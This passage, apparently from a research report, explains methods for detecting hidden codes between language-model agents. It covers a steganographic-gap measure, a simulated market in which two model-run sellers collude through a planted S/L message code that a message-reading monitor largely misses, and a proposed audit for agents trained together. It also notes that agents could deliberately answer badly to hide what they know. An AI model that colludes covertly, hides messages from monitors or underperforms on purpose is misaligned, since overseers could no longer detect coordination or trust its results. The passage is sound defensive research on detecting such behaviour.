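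The outsider also has to be as capable as the receiver. A weaker outsider may fail to use open information, which creates a gap even when there is no code. Or it may gain more from a clear explanation because it needs more help, which makes the gap negative. An unfamiliar style can also lower its accuracy. In the experiment with capitalised headings, the outsider was right 48% of the time, but 65% of the time when it first rewrote the summary in its own style. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outsiders, because a gap that remains with very capable ones is better evidence of a code. A receiver with information about the test may also hide its ability by deliberately answering badly.

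### Watching how a partner reacts

The steganographic gap measures what a receiver can learn from a message, even if the receiver never acts on it. Denamganaï tests whether the receiver does act, using a method that builds on the causal influence measure. That measure substitutes one message for another, whereas Denamganaï's method changes only the wording and keeps the meaning. It then compares the partner's reaction with an outsider's.

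The test used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all run by the same language model. Two of the sellers had a private arrangement that the second should keep its price if a message from the first began with S and lower it if the message began with L. The first seller's messages came from a script in which the S and L versions of each remark meant the same thing.

Denamganaï replayed each recorded situation to the second seller many times, with the original message and with a paraphrase. The outsider was a fresh copy of the same model in the same seat, without the private instructions or notes. For each listener, the shift in behaviour is the total variation distance between its actions after the two versions, and

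gap = partner's shift − outsider's shift

The gap was 0.59 with the code and −0.01 when the two sellers had a joint reward but no code. It was also close to zero when nobody colluded and when the first seller announced its plans openly.

A language model given only the messages did much worse. It reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets when given just the first seller's messages. With every seller's messages, it reported collusion in nine of the ten markets where nobody colluded, but in only six of the ten with the code.

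The experimenter deliberately planted a code that paraphrasing removes, so the result shows that the test works when its assumptions hold. The test can't detect a code in the meaning of a message, such as a choice of topic. And because the outsider has the same weights as the partner, the gap shrinks if the weights contain the convention. Denamganaï suggests a "ladder of outsiders" to find where a convention comes from. One outsider would also receive a summary of the pair's past exchanges, and another would be a different company's model. The convention came from the pair's shared history if the gap disappears with the first outsider, and it is in the weights if the gap grows with the second.

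### A proposal for agents trained on a correlation-based score

The steganographic gap could be adapted to agents that train together on a correlation-based score, though no one appears to have published an experiment that does this.

The main obstacle is choosing the auditing task. If Anna and Ben share a random tag, asking Ben whether an essay deserves to pass would produce no gap, because the tag contains nothing about merit. A better task is to show Ben one of Anna's reports and two essays, and ask which essay the report is about. The tag helps Ben answer, and the scorer always knows the right answer without a trusted evaluation.

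The outsider would be a model with the same starting weights and the same amount of training, but from a different group. Ben and the outsider would both see a few of Anna's earlier reports with the matching essays, so that either could pick up an obvious rule such as "long means pass". In the running example, they would choose the right essay this often:

| What Anna reports | Ben | Outsider | Gap (percentage points) |
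|---|---|---|---|
| an honest verdict | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| length | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| a coin flip from a private rule | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| an honest verdict and a private 8-bit tag | 99.9% | 66% | 34 |

A reader's own verdicts on the two essays differ half of the time, and in those cases Anna's verdict points to the right essay 82% of the time. The reader has to guess the other half of the time, so the honest figure is 66%. With 100 trials each, two equally good guessers would differ by more than about 13 points only one time in 20, so gaps of 25 or 34 points would be clear.

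Long written reviews usually make it obvious which essay they are about, so both agents would score near 100%, leaving no room for a gap. To prevent this, the scorer could use pairs of essays on the same topic, or first remove names and quotations from the reviews.

Three comparisons would help to interpret a gap:

- To check that the outsider is as capable as Ben, the scorer can give both of them reports by an honest agent that neither has trained with. They should do equally well.
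- To look for a secret that Anna and Ben exchanged earlier, it can compare Ben with a copy of Ben that has no memory of earlier contact.
- To look for a convention that several training groups have in common, it can add an outsider from another developer, as on Denamganaï's ladder.

The test would still miss a private rule that every outsider knew, and Ben could hide what he knows by choosing the wrong essay on purpose. The test would also be poor at detecting common ancestry. If Ben shares half of Anna's errors, he picks the right essay 70% of the time, and 100 trials can't reliably distinguish 70% from 66%.

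### Which test detects which cause

The table compares the tests on four causes of a high score. The cheap signal is length. Agents with common ancestry share half of their errors. The private convention is a secret hash of each essay's identifier, which the agents learned in joint training. In the last column, Anna and Ben exchange a list of random verdicts, one for each essay, before they start.

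| Test | Cheap signal | Common ancestry | Private convention | Prior secret exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| different identifiers, order and seeds | no change | no change | score falls to 0 | score falls to 0 only if the agents need the identifiers or the order to use the list |
| rewording the reports | no change to verdicts | no change to verdicts | removes many tags, but no verdicts | removes many tags, but no verdicts |
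| swapping partners | score falls only with partners who don't use length | score falls with unrelated partners | score falls to 0 | score falls to 0 |
| checking each agent's verdicts | fails if length is unrelated to merit | passes | coin flips fail, but honest verdicts with tags pass | random verdicts fail, but copied ones pass |
| counting errors that both agents make | too many | too many | too many with coin flips, normal with tags | too many |
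| adapted steganographic gap (proposal) | none if the outsider can learn the rule | very small | large | large if the outsider has no access to the list |
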